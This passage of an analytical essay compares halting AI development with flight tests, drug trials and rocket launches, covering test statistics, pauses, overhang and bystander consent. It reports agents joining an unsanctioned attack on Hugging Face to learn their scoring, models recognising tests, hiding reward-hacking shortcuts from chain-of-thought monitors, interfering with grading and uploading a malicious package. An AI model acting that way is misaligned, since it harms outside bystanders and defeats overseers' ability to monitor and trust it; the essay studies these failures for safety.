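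The regulator's investigators found no manufacturing or dosing error that could explain the reactions. They attributed the reactions to an effect of the drug in people that the animal tests had not predicted. British scientists later traced the difference to a group of immune cells that carry the drug's target in humans but not in the monkeys. Giving the monkeys a higher dose would therefore probably not have revealed the problem.

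An official inquiry under Gordon Duff, a professor of molecular medicine, published its final report that December with 22 recommendations. According to CORDIS's *Experts call for tighter safety procedures for human drug trials*, it recommended that new high-risk drugs be given to one person first, a practice called sentinel dosing. For drugs that affect the immune system, it suggested that patients with the disease might sometimes be more suitable than healthy volunteers. PharmaTimes' *Final ESG report recommends new safeguards for first-in-man trials* reports that the inquiry also called for cautious dosing, more information sharing and access for regulators to independent experts.

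The hazard appeared soon after dosing, so a gap of a few hours after the first dose would probably have spared five of the men. No hold point could have spared the first man, because nothing measured before his dose had given a warning. Drug trials can therefore have hidden hazards, as AI training can, and researchers limit the damage by exposing one person at a time.

### What a clean record proves

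A test programme can also miss a hazard simply because the harm is uncommon. If the true rate of harm is *p*, the chance of seeing none in *n* independent tests is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Statisticians usually ask how high *p* could be while still leaving a 5 per cent chance of a clean record:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

This is the upper 95 per cent bound. The table gives it for several numbers of clean tests.

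| Tests without harm | Highest rate within the bound | Events in a million uses at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 63% | 632,000 |
| 6 | 39% | 393,000 |
| 30 | 9.5% | 95,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 3 million | 0.0001% | 1 |

Above about 30 tests, dividing three by the number of tests gives nearly the same answer.

How much evidence is enough depends on how many people or uses the next step involves. The 3+3 rule lets a cancer trial move to a higher dose after three clean results, although these only put an upper bound of 63 per cent on the rate of harm. Such weak evidence is acceptable because the next step exposes only three more patients, about two of whom would be harmed at that rate. After 3,000 clean runs, an AI developer has a much tighter bound of about 0.1 per cent, but a million uses at that rate would produce 1,000 harmful events.

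Rare events are especially easy to miss in testing. If a model does something dangerous once in 100,000 uses, there is a 97 per cent chance that 3,000 test runs would miss it, but a million uses would produce about ten cases. If a single case could be catastrophic, no practical number of ordinary test runs would be reassuring.

The calculation also assumes that the tests are a fair sample of use. A developer who ran 30 tasks a hundred times each would have 3,000 results but might know little about any other task. Drug researchers face this problem too, since healthy young volunteers differ from the elderly patients who may take the drug. AI adds a further difficulty, because the model may be able to distinguish a test from real use.

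### Models that recognise tests

Unlike a drug molecule, whose chemistry is the same whether or not anyone is studying it, a language model may behave differently if it has evaluation awareness, the ability to tell that it is being tested. It might behave well because it expects someone to check, or deliberately do badly on a test of dangerous skills. A model can also look more dangerous than it is, if it misbehaves because it concludes that nothing in a simulation has real consequences.

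Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured this ability in *EvalDetectBench*. They collected 746 records of AI models at work, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. Some were conversations and others were longer tasks, mostly coding. The researchers showed each record to 12 models and asked up to five questions about whether it came from a test. The record's score was the share of answers that pointed to a test.

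The researchers calculated how often a randomly chosen test record scored higher than a randomly chosen record of real use, counting ties as half. Guessing would give 0.5 and perfect recognition 1. The results ranged from 0.76, for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5, to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. Within each company's family of closed models, the newest did best. The results for OpenAI's models, for example, rose from 0.78 to 0.80 and then 0.83.

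Li and colleagues built on a 2025 study by Needham and colleagues, which tested nine models on 1,000 records from 61 sources. The best scored 0.83 overall and 0.95 on tasks in which a model acts as an agent. Those figures are not directly comparable with the newer ones. Li and colleagues found that a set of questions chosen for one model could understate another's ability by up to 0.08. Differences in which model had produced the records of real use also accounted for about 11 per cent of the variation in scores. Small differences between models therefore mean little, but every model did much better than chance.

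These experiments measured whether a model can recognise a test when asked, not how often it wonders about this unprompted or whether it then changes its behaviour. Models' written reasoning provides some evidence of how often they wonder unprompted. According to Li and colleagues, Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, saw Claude 3.7 Sonnet reason about being tested in up to a third of runs in one set of experiments. Anthropic reported that the rate of such remarks by Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from 20 to 80 per cent during training. Counting remarks gives only a minimum, since a model may recognise a test without mentioning it.

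If recognition does change behaviour, a clean record is much weaker evidence of safety. Suppose a model recognised 2,700 of 3,000 tests and always behaved well in those. Only the other 300 would provide evidence about ordinary use, so the upper bound would rise from 0.1 to 1 per cent, or up to 10,000 events in a million uses. If it recognised every test, even a million clean runs would set no bound on how often it misbehaves in ordinary use.

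OpenAI says its newer models can often detect when they are being tested, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026). The company also monitors models during training and internal use, and has AI agents search for misbehaviour. Monitoring real work avoids part of the problem because the work is not a test, but it may detect harm only after it has happened.

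### Written reasoning as a warning sign

Many current models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. This text can reveal a plan to cheat before the model carries it out, which makes it one of the closest things AI developers have to a damping measurement. But it can become less informative when developers train against what it reveals, a problem that damping measurements don't have.

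Google found an example in one of its own training runs. A penalty for taking shortcuts had accidentally applied to a model's written reasoning, as Dragan and Popa (2026) explain in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*. Here a shortcut means earning a high score without doing the task as intended. The run was small and did not contribute to any released model. Cheng (2026) quotes the results from Google's safety report in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*:

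- Open discussion of shortcuts in the reasoning, measured by the frequency of related terms, fell by 61 per cent.
- Features of the solutions associated with shortcuts became 26 per cent more common.
- The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent.

The number of shortcuts the model took silently roughly quadrupled, if the features of its solutions are a fair guide, yet someone who read only the reasoning would have thought the problem was shrinking. In a comparable run where the penalty was computed without the reasoning, the model discussed shortcuts about as often at the end as at the start. That is good evidence that the penalty caused the silence, though one small run is not enough to estimate how large the effect would be elsewhere. Mowshowitz recounts in *The Most Forbidden Technique* that earlier research at OpenAI had also found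 that models can learn to hide their intentions under this kind of training.

Developers can avoid penalising what a model writes, and Google says it does. But written reasoning may become a weaker warning sign anyway. In OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Wang, Low and colleagues (2026) studied two abilities that could make it less informative: solving problems without writing the reasoning down, and controlling what the written reasoning contains. Models with lower perplexity before post-training were better at solving problems without written reasoning. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models could improve control over its contents. The researchers call their measures imperfect, but expect the reasoning of more capable models to be harder to monitor.

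If they are right, the fall in perplexity that OpenAI reported this year is also reducing what its monitors can detect. The UK's AI Security Institute has found a similar trend in its tests of unreleased models. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) reports that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor AI agents are weakening, some faster than the institute expected.

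Developers can also miss the change because no test for it exists yet. Cheng points out that Gemini 3.1 Pro is unusually good at controlling its written reasoning, but the benchmark that showed this did not exist when Google released the model.

### Whether the first serious failure will come with a warning

Amodei's September essay is optimistic about what developers can learn from failures. He interprets the attack on Hugging Face, which did little economic damage, as a warning about what more capable agents with similar faults could do. He calls today's models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" into what can go wrong, whereas those of 2023 were too weak to deceive anyone or launch attacks. He compares studying those earlier models for signs of future danger to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He argues that another year or two of studying current models could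 greatly reduce the risk.

This is close to the reasoning behind envelope expansion. Faults appear while their consequences are small, and developers correct them before going further. Amodei also estimates in the essay how much time is left. He fears that a similar group of agents could be capable of taking over the whole internet within six to twelve months.

Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on the dangers of advanced AI, argues in *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities* (2022) that small failures don't provide enough protection. He says developers must succeed on the "first critical try", the first time they run a system capable of killing everyone if its goals are wrong. In his view, they can experiment safely only on weaker systems, and nobody will be left to correct their methods if those methods then fail on a stronger system under new conditions.

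A weak model that wanted to escape human control might behave well because an attempt would fail. Once it was strong enough to succeed, the same goals could produce different behaviour. Its earlier good behaviour would then be no more informative than the monkeys' tolerance of TGN1412. This could happen even if the model's ability grew gradually, as long as it reached a point at which rebellion became worthwhile.

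Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, agreed in his reply, *Where I Agree and Disagree with Eliezer* (2022), that people must get the first critical try right, but argued that they can learn a lot from experiments and failures beforehand. Weaker models can show milder forms of the same problems, and researchers can develop and compare remedies on them. The incidents of 2026 support this reply, because models attacked other organisations' systems and tried to interfere with their own grading while people could still find out and respond.

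Another reply is that abilities grow gradually. *On Google's Safety Plan* observes that a new release can look like a large jump to users even though its developer saw continuous progress. A developer that tests models throughout training may therefore get warnings that the public does not. The same essay adds that continuous progress can still be very fast, and a warning that arrives a week before the danger is of little use.

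Neither reply fully answers Yudkowsky. The known incidents are the ones that people noticed, so they cannot show how many others went unseen. Each incident makes the next model safer if developers correct the cause of the failure, but if they only train away the visible behaviour, they may end up with a model that fails in the same way and hides it better, as happened on a small scale in Google's run.

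The evidence so far favours Amodei and Christiano's view that present models give useful warnings. It gives much weaker support to the assumption that future models will keep giving them. For that, dangerous goals would have to remain visible as models become more capable, and the measurements by OpenAI and the AI Security Institute suggest that at least one way of detecting them is getting worse.

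### Interpretability and forecasts

A flight tester who distrusts a damping trend can compare it with a mathematical model of the wing. For AI, the nearest equivalent would be an explanation of what happens inside the network, which interpretability researchers are trying to produce. They record activations, the numbers the network computes as it runs, and look for patterns that correspond to particular ideas or intentions.

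This has already helped with evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. Li and colleagues describe research that detected it in the activations of Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta, and other work that found it increases predictably with model size in four families of open models. Several teams have also strengthened or suppressed the associated activation pattern and found that the model's behaviour on safety tests changed. A developer can therefore check a clean test result by suppressing the pattern. If the model then behaves worse, its good behaviour may have depended partly on recognising the test.

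Such a check does not depend on the model's own account of what it has detected. However, researchers can only look for patterns they have thought of. Suppressing one pattern may also disturb others, so a change in behaviour is not conclusive. The technique requires access to the model's weights, or at least its activations, so an outside evaluator who can only send the model questions would have to rely on the developer's results.

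Researchers can test their detection methods on models with known faults. For *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Anthropic researchers trained a model to pursue a hidden goal and asked four teams to find it. The three teams that could examine the model's weights and training data succeeded, while the team without that access did not. NASA ran a similar test in 2001, when it attached a small experimental wing to an F-15 and flew the plane until flutter destroyed the wing, which let engineers compare their predictions with the actual result. But the Anthropic researchers planted the goal in a fairly weak model, so the teams' success gives only modest confidence that auditors could find a goal that arose by itself in a much stronger one.

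Capability forecasts can help developers estimate when models will be capable enough for dangerous goals to be catastrophic, but they cannot reveal whether a model has such goals. A developer that expected its next model to be that capable could require much stronger evidence of safety before training it. Because particular skills are hard to forecast, the developer should set the hold point well before the predicted date, as flight testers set their limit well below the predicted flutter speed.

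Tests of a model's abilities can also replace some of the evidence about what it chooses to do. Google DeepMind's *Evaluating frontier models for stealth and situational awareness* tests whether models understand their own circumstances and can find ways around oversight. A model that lacks these abilities is very unlikely to carry out a hidden plan successfully, whatever its goals. Developers therefore don't have to trust its good behaviour, provided that it tried its best on the tests. Once a model passes the tests, they need another argument.

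Developers can often detect hazards that depend mainly on a model's abilities, such as helping someone make a weapon, by testing those abilities directly. For these hazards, warning signs appear before the next step about as reliably in AI training as in drug trials. The argument for relying on halts could fail if a model hides its intentions, because reviewers might see nothing wrong at any hold point before the harm. Nobody knows whether interpretability will improve quickly enough to prevent that.

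Developers could still treat the loss of a warning sign as a reason to stop, as flight test operators may when they lose data. A developer could limit the share of shortcuts its models take without mentioning them, measured on tasks where it can detect the shortcuts independently. In Google's run that share more than tripled. A developer with a limit of 20 per cent would have halted the run before it finished, without waiting for an unmentioned shortcut to hurt anyone.

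## What a halt leaves in place

Even a timely halt has to bring the test to a safe state, where the hazard is no longer growing. Flight testers can usually reach that state within minutes, but drug researchers often have to wait for it. AI developers have to do more than stop the training run to reach it.

### Aircraft, drugs and stored weights

A pilot who meets trouble near the edge of the flight envelope can usually slow down and return to conditions the team has already cleared. Damping that fell as the aircraft sped up generally recovers as it slows. When a warning appeared on the X-59's second flight, the aircraft was back on the ground nine minutes after take-off. Once an aircraft has landed and parked, it poses little danger to its pilot. Slowing down cannot undo some failures, such as flutter that has already broken a wing.

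Doctors can stop giving a drug but can rarely remove a dose already given. If the drug's half-life is 12 hours, about 3 per cent of it remains after two and a half days. Many antibodies have half-lives of two or three weeks, so the same decline takes 10 to 15 weeks, and a reaction may outlast the drug. Suspending the TGN1412 trial could therefore protect only people who had not yet received the drug. Even so, the amount of a drug in the body normally falls without anyone acting.

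Weights do not decay, so the checkpoint that a halted run leaves on the company's computers will be just as capable a year later. Someone could steal it, use it inside the company or train it further. The effects of a model's past actions may also remain. Gangwar (2026), in *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks*, mentions that Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public library of Python software. Switching off the model would not have removed the package or any copies people had downloaded.

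The company could delete the weights so that nobody could steal or use them, but investigators would then lose the model they most needed to study. The staff would still know how to build another, and rebuilding it would get cheaper as training methods improved. A drug company that abandons a compound also still knows how to make it, but it needs the FDA's permission to resume a trial that the agency has put on hold. An AI company in the United States can repeat a training run without anyone's permission.

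Better security can make stored weights safer without destroying them. Gangwar reports that Anthropic has set up highly restricted computing clusters to protect its models from theft, and has found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. That figure is better evidence of how much needed fixing than of how much remains.

A halt before pretraining begins leaves the least behind, because there are no new weights to protect. It also leaves less for rivals to copy. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) argues that a US slowdown would slow China as well, because Chinese companies would have worse American models and algorithms to steal and weaker models to use for distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs.

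### Halting release

A company can halt a model's release, a training run, or the research that makes models more capable. Halting release mainly prevents outsiders from misusing a finished model. Anthropic paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers, the programs that screen for dangerous uses. Amodei wrote that the classifiers "were not yet at the standard" that more capable models require (quoted in Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*).

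In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Axios, 24 November), Mills (2026) reports that both companies have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones. More than two dozen people familiar with the companies' internal debates told Mills that many employees no longer believed these models could be released safely, and that the models had been difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Employees were also debating whether to reserve future frontier models for internal use.

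Mills's sources are anonymous and the article gives few details of the tests, so it is better evidence of what employees fear than of what the models did. But the models that attacked Hugging Face were also unreleased. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and that the company's responsibility starts in training and covers its own use of models. An unreleased model can still break into other systems, be stolen and help build its successor. Similarly, thalidomide reached American patients while the FDA was refusing to approve it for sale.

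Limiting internal use addresses more of the hazard. Johnson reports that Anthropic delayed the full internal deployment of one frontier model while the company continued testing and strengthened its monitoring and controls. The weights still existed, but fewer people and programs could use them.

### Halting a training run

On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, mainly to improve the security of the model's weights and the quality of its alignment, meaning how reliably it acts as its developers intend. According to the passage quoted by StanislavKrym (2026) in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, neither an incident nor a credible concern that one had occurred prompted the decision. Anthropic could extend the delay "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security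 progress by January". That condition includes no test that an outsider could check, and it leaves the decision to the company.

Anthropic kept selling its existing models and continued smaller-scale research and development, which Amodei expected to make up "some (but far from all) of the delay" (Rojas, 2026, *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*). It also kept the unreleased models it had already trained. But its staffing changed. Dozens of technical staff had moved from the core capability teams to alignment, security and safeguards work in recent months, and more than 100 others were now following, including several of the most senior capabilities leads (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*).

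Some news coverage confused this delay with the separate pause in releases, as in the headline of Nolan (2026), *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*. The difference matters for safety because a company still has a finished model after pausing a release, but not after delaying a pretraining run.

One reader of StanislavKrym's post questioned whether the delay was real, suggesting that Anthropic might have just finished pretraining other models and be switching its chips to post-training as part of its normal cycle. Moving more than 100 people to safety work would be a lot of effort just to disguise a normal schedule, but outsiders cannot see how the chips are being used. Embedded evaluators could check this with access to the company's computing records.

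The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, estimated from its model that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario's “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*). That is about one day for every two or three weeks of delay. The main assumption is that research and development continues during the delay. If researchers keep improving their methods on smaller runs, the large run starts later but gets more out of each operation, so it makes up most of the lost time.

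Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the delay. The group also wants all AI research and development paused as soon as possible, so it may be inclined to see a voluntary delay as inadequate. But it was more favorable toward another Anthropic measure, the 14-day wait before using a new model for capabilities research. It expects that wait, if adopted throughout the period of rapid progress, to postpone full automation of AI research by a median of about two weeks.

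Amodei called the six-week delay "very substantial" because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. His view is compatible with the AI Futures estimate, because six weeks can be a large part of one company's lead and still make little difference to when dangerous capabilities arrive.

### Halting research

A halt must cover research into better training methods if it is to postpone dangerous capabilities by much more than a few days. In flight testing and drug trials, there is usually no reason to stop research during a halt. The V-22 team used the aircraft's long grounding to study failures and rebuild emergency procedures, and none of that work put a pilot at risk. AI research during a halt, often done with the help of models already in use, can also make the next model safer, but it may make that model more capable at the same time.

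A halt cannot take away what researchers know, but it can limit the chips they use for experiments. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a simple model of how the two combine, taken from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

software progress ∝ *L*^0.55 × *K*^0.45

Here *L* is research labour, whether human or AI, and *K* is the computing power available for experiments. Tadepalli applies this idea to METR's findings and estimates that AI itself contributed less than half of the recent speed-up at Anthropic, rather than the 80 per cent METR guessed, because the company would have had good reason to expand its research computing power as well. If so, restricting that computing power would be an effective way to slow progress.

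Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose such a restriction. Companies would disclose how they divide their computing power, an independent auditor would verify the figures, and the companies would shift some of that power from capabilities research to safety research and serving customers. In one illustration, the share for capabilities research falls from 64 to 19 per cent. If labour and total computing power stayed the same, progress under Tadepalli's formula would slow to (19/64)^0.45, or about 58 per cent, of its former rate. Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15 per cent cap starting in January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself, by a year. They think a year is probably still too short to prevent AI from taking over, and want governments to use it to set up something more durable.

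Restricting only the newest model achieves less. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026), which uses the AI Futures Project's forecasting model, explains that research would continue with the best model already in use, only slightly behind the newest.

Johnson reports that Amodei is open to limiting computing power for research but is more enthusiastic about blocking the training and deployment of models that lack matching safeguards. Amodei thinks blocking them would give companies a reason to build safer technology. Lifland favours the limit on computing power and expects disputes over which models to block, because the science of risk assessment is undeveloped. An auditor could probably verify a company's use of chips more easily than the safety of a model. But the limit would slow a company with excellent safeguards as much as a careless one.

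### The overhang argument

One objection to pausing is that progress may build up in the meantime and take effect all at once when training resumes. This stored progress is called an overhang. If training efficiency improves by a factor *g* each year and a pause lasts *t* years, the effective compute of the next run on the same hardware grows by

*g*^*t*

With *g* = 6 and a six-month pause, this is the square root of 6, or about 2.4. A six-week delay gives about 1.2. Any chips the company added during the pause would make the step larger.

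A 2.4-fold step is smaller than the fourfold step that Anthropic's first safety policy allowed between evaluations. The pause also does not make the later model stronger than it would otherwise have been. If a company had planned training runs in January and July, and a six-month pause cancelled the first, the July run would use no more effective compute than originally planned. But the pause could remove a hold point, because the company would lose the January model and with it the chance to find faults in a weaker system before building a stronger one.

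Overhang also reduces the time a pause gains. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) calculates that the 14-day wait would gain 84 days over six generations of models. This figure assumes that no overhang builds up and no other progress happens during the waits.

The 2.4-fold figure assumes that research continues at full speed. If a company cut its experiments as in Larsen and Dean's illustration, and efficiency grew at 58 per cent of its former rate, the next run after six months would be about 1.7 times as large. If capabilities research stopped everywhere, better training methods would not add to the increase, though factories could still be making chips. Overhang is therefore a stronger objection to halting training alone than to halting both training and research.

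The argument also leaves out safety work. In September, Amodei proposed slowing capabilities so that risk prevention would have time to keep up, and a larger step may be safer than a smaller one if safeguards have improved enough. Six weeks is long enough for some security tasks, such as moving weights to a restricted cluster, but much less likely to be enough for alignment. Lifland believes that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. A company that spent the pause only on better training methods would have the overhang without any safety gains to offset it.

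Finally, a developer can divide the larger step. After a six-month pause, it could begin with about 41 per cent of the operations planned for the full run. At the improved efficiency, these would give as much effective compute as the full run would have given before the pause. The developer could test the result before continuing, much as the X-59 team began its second flight by repeating a condition from the first. The comparison with a full run before the pause would be imperfect, because a checkpoint from the middle of a long run often performs worse than a finished model trained with the same computation. Dividing the step would also take more time, and a company that has just paused may be reluctant to accept further delay. Whoever orders the halt should therefore set the size of the first step before allowing training to resume.

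## Who bears the risk and whether they agreed to it

By the time anyone orders a halt, somebody has already run the risk of the step that prompted it. In the older fields that person is usually a volunteer. The X-59's pilot knew the aircraft was unproven, and a healthy person who joins a phase I trial signs a form that describes what the drug might do. AI development can expose bystanders, which gives rise to an objection to the analogy:

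1. Raising risk in steps is permissible in flight tests and phase I trials partly because the people exposed have accepted it.
2. Frontier AI development can expose the general public, and nobody has asked them.
3. Therefore, part of what makes stepwise exposure permissible is missing from AI development, even if its halts work just as well.

A prompt halt might keep the harm equally small in a flight test and an AI test, but someone harmed by the AI test could complain that they never agreed to the risk, and a test pilot could not.

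### What consent does in research

Modern rules on consent go back to the Nuremberg Code, ten principles that American judges set out in 1947 after trying German doctors for experiments on prisoners. The first principle makes voluntary consent essential. Later ones allow volunteers to leave and require the experimenter to stop if continuing is likely to cause injury or death. The Belmont Report, which a US national commission completed in 1978, rests on respect for persons, beneficence and justice. Consent falls under respect for persons. Beneficence requires researchers to limit harm and weigh it against the benefits, and justice concerns who bears the burdens of research and who gains from it.

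Consent makes an action permissible by waiving a right. Segal and Wendler (2024), in *The Normative Power of Consent and Limits on Research Risks*, compare it to letting someone into your home when it would be wrong for them to enter without your permission. *Human Challenge Studies to Accelerate Coronavirus Vaccine Licensure* calls volunteers' consent a major reason researchers may expose them to risks that their own health care does not require.

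Consent alone does not make research ethical. *What Makes Clinical Research Ethical?* (Emanuel, Wendler and Grady, 2000) lists it as one of seven requirements. For example, the research must also be valuable and scientifically valid, and independent reviewers must examine it.

Segal and Wendler argue that some risks are too high even for willing adults. They imagine a study with ten volunteers, a 50 per cent risk of death and a one in 10,000 chance of slightly improving the treatment of a common illness. If enough people had the illness, the expected benefit could outweigh the deaths, but the study would still be wrong. They reason that people are better off without the power to authorise such risks, because everyone makes mistakes and hardly anyone would gain from having that power.

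The limits on risk are much lower for people who cannot consent, such as adults with severe dementia. If a study offers them no benefit, international guidelines allow researchers to enrol them only if the risk is minimal, or if it is slightly higher and the research has compelling social value. Minimal risk usually means no more risk than people face in daily life. Most adults exposed to AI can decide for themselves, but they have had no more say than patients who cannot. More than two billion of the people exposed are children.

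A volunteer can also withdraw consent partway through a trial. Someone who worries about AI can stop using a chatbot, but cannot opt out of the risk that an AI agent will attack the hospital or bank they depend on.

### AI tests that reach bystanders

Testing can put people outside the company at risk before a model is released, as the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 showed. OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of AI agents that it had meant to isolate from one another. Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, later investigated. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board. About 700 of them joined the attack, even though agents acknowledged in their written reasoning that it was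 outside their assigned tasks. They seem to have joined mainly to learn how the test was scored.

The investigators spent six days at OpenAI. They had more than a thousand very long records to examine, so they used AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable, for much of the reading. The counts are therefore approximate, but an error of a hundred agents in either direction would make no difference to the people affected.

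Hugging Face said the attackers got into five customer datasets, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). Nobody was hurt, but neither Hugging Face nor those customers had agreed to take part in OpenAI's test. After the attack, OpenAI said it was building more isolated test environments and restricting internet access. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that AI companies can no longer guarantee that agents will stay inside their test environments, and that researchers doubt better security alone will prevent similar incidents.

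California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November. In the complaint, he calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). He accuses the company of misleading the public about safety and of creating a public nuisance, which in California law means interfering with rights that a community shares. The nuisance claim suits the problem of bystanders well, because the state does not have to name each person who was put at risk without agreeing to it.

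The complaint also concerns what the public knew. Xinhua reports that, according to the state, OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. If that is right, even people who followed OpenAI's announcements could not have made an informed judgement about the risk. No court has yet tested these allegations. OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the suit singles out the company for a challenge every major AI laboratory has identified, and pointed to the technical and independent reports published since the attack (quoted in Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

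California wants a court to order OpenAI to end the alleged practices and give up any profits from them. It also seeks $2,500 from each of two defendants for each violation. If the court counted 80 incidents as one violation each, the total would be $400,000, which is trivial for OpenAI. It could be much larger if the court counted every person the company misled. The order would matter more because it could change how OpenAI runs its tests, but it would come long after the people affected had been exposed.

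### How medicine treats bystanders

Drug trials occasionally endanger bystanders too. In a human challenge trial, researchers deliberately infect volunteers to study a disease or test a vaccine, and a volunteer might pass the infection on. US regulations protect volunteers carefully, but they set no specific limit on the risks to people outside a study and do not require their consent, according to Steel (2026) in *Why Engage Communities in Biomedical Research?*. Shah, Kimmelman and colleagues (2018), in *Bystander risk, social value, and ethics of human research*, found that existing rules and ethics reviews deal poorly with these risks.

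Shah and several co-authors had served on a panel that considered whether to infect volunteers with Zika, a virus that spreads through mosquitoes and sex and can cause severe birth defects. The panel held that risks to bystanders must be close to zero, because bystanders generally cannot know about the risks, protect themselves or consent. It concluded that a trial could be justified in principle if it adequately protected volunteers and bystanders. But according to The Hastings Center, a bioethics institute, the panel opposed going ahead at the time because it was unclear whether the trial would speed up a vaccine enough to justify the risk.

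According to the University of Washington's *Clinical trials' ethical liability*, Shah and colleagues proposed that in later cases funding agencies look out for studies that pose a substantial risk to bystanders who cannot protect themselves, and for studies with contentious risks and uncertain social value. A small group of specialists from a national list would then review those studies. Frontier AI training would probably qualify for this review on the first ground alone.

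Containment can take the place of bystanders' consent. *Human infection challenge studies in endemic settings and/or low-income and middle-income countries* suggests strict biosafety and isolating volunteers while they are contagious, which is a considerable burden on them but leaves the neighbours almost as safe as before. An AI developer could likewise test agents on computers with no outside connection. The tests would be slower and less realistic, but that burden would fall on the developer instead of the public.

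### Test ranges and rocket launches

Flight testing also relies on containment. US rules (14 CFR 91.305) allow flight tests only over open water or sparsely populated areas, and only where there is little air traffic, so a crash will probably hurt only the crew.

Rocket launches are a harder comparison, because they endanger people who never agreed to the risk and the government permits them anyway. Under eCFR's *Safety Requirements* (14 CFR 450.101), the risk to the public from a launch must not exceed 1 × 10⁻⁴ expected casualties, or one in every 10,000 launches on average. A casualty is a death or serious injury. If an accident has probability *p* and would on average hurt *N* people, the condition is

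*p* × *N* ≤ 10⁻⁴

A one in 1,000 chance of an accident that hurts 0.1 people on average would use up the whole risk allowance. The separate limit on risk to any one member of the public is one in a million per launch. For workers at neighbouring launch facilities, the limit is ten times that.

Operators often meet these limits by preparing to end the flight. They set boundaries beforehand on where the rocket may go, and the safety system must abort the flight if the rocket crosses one, or if the tracking data become invalid and further flight might take it across one. According to the FAA regulations, the system may cut the engines or break up the vehicle. Traditionally a range safety officer on the ground sends the command, though many newer rockets carry automatic systems. The Space Shuttle had explosive charges for this purpose even though it carried a crew, so an officer might have had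 to kill astronauts who had accepted the risk to protect people on the ground who hadn't accepted it.

A launch can go ahead without the consent of the people it endangers, but the rules for stopping it are stricter as a result. An operator cannot wait for proof that the rocket is about to hit a town. The operator must also appoint a safety official who can examine every part of the operation independently and take concerns directly to the person in charge. AI developers could adopt both requirements for tests that might affect outsiders.

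The calculation changes for a step that might kill everyone. With *N* at about eight billion, the limit on expected casualties requires

*p* ≤ 10⁻⁴ / (8 × 10⁹) = 1.25 × 10⁻¹⁴

That is one chance in 80 trillion. Showing by testing that the risk is this low, at the usual 95 per cent confidence, would take about 240 trillion tests without a catastrophe, or more than seven million years at one test a second. The tests would also have to reproduce the conditions in which the catastrophe could happen, so running them would endanger everyone.

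A theoretical proof of safety would not get the figure low enough either, because the reasoning might be wrong. If the chance of a serious mistake in the argument were only one in a million, and such a mistake carried a one in 1,000 chance of catastrophe, the risk would be one in a billion, which is 80,000 times the limit.

Developers would struggle to show that they meet even the falling-debris rule's looser limit, which covers individual risk, though applying that rule to human extinction may seem unfair. If an event would kill everyone, each person's risk equals the probability of the event, so this limit would allow a one-in-a-million chance of extinction. That amounts to 8,000 expected deaths, 80 million times what the limit on collective risk allows. Developers would still need about three million clean tests, and even those could be uninformative if the model recognized that it was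 being tested.

The launch rules also cover severe accidents without relying only on their probability. If a foreseeable failure would cause more than 0.001 casualties on average when it happened, the FAA requires the operator to be able to abort the flight or demonstrate that the vehicle is reliable enough. *FAA Protection Criteria for FSSystems and Abort* describes this measure as replacing an older rule that required a highly reliable safety system on every guided launch. Applied to AI, the measure would require a dependable way to stop any model whose failure could be disastrous, however unlikely the developer thought that failure was. Even purpose-built systems can be slow, as when SpaceX's first full Starship flight went out of control in April 2023 and the rocket took about 40 seconds to break up after the destruct command. The delay hurt nobody because the rocket was over the Gulf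 of Mexico.

### New technology as an experiment on society

Philosophers of technology have considered what could replace consent when an experiment involves a whole society. In *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology*, Van de Poel (2015) calls a technology experimental if people have too little experience of using it to judge its benefits and risks. Introducing such a technology is then a social experiment, even if nobody intends it to be.

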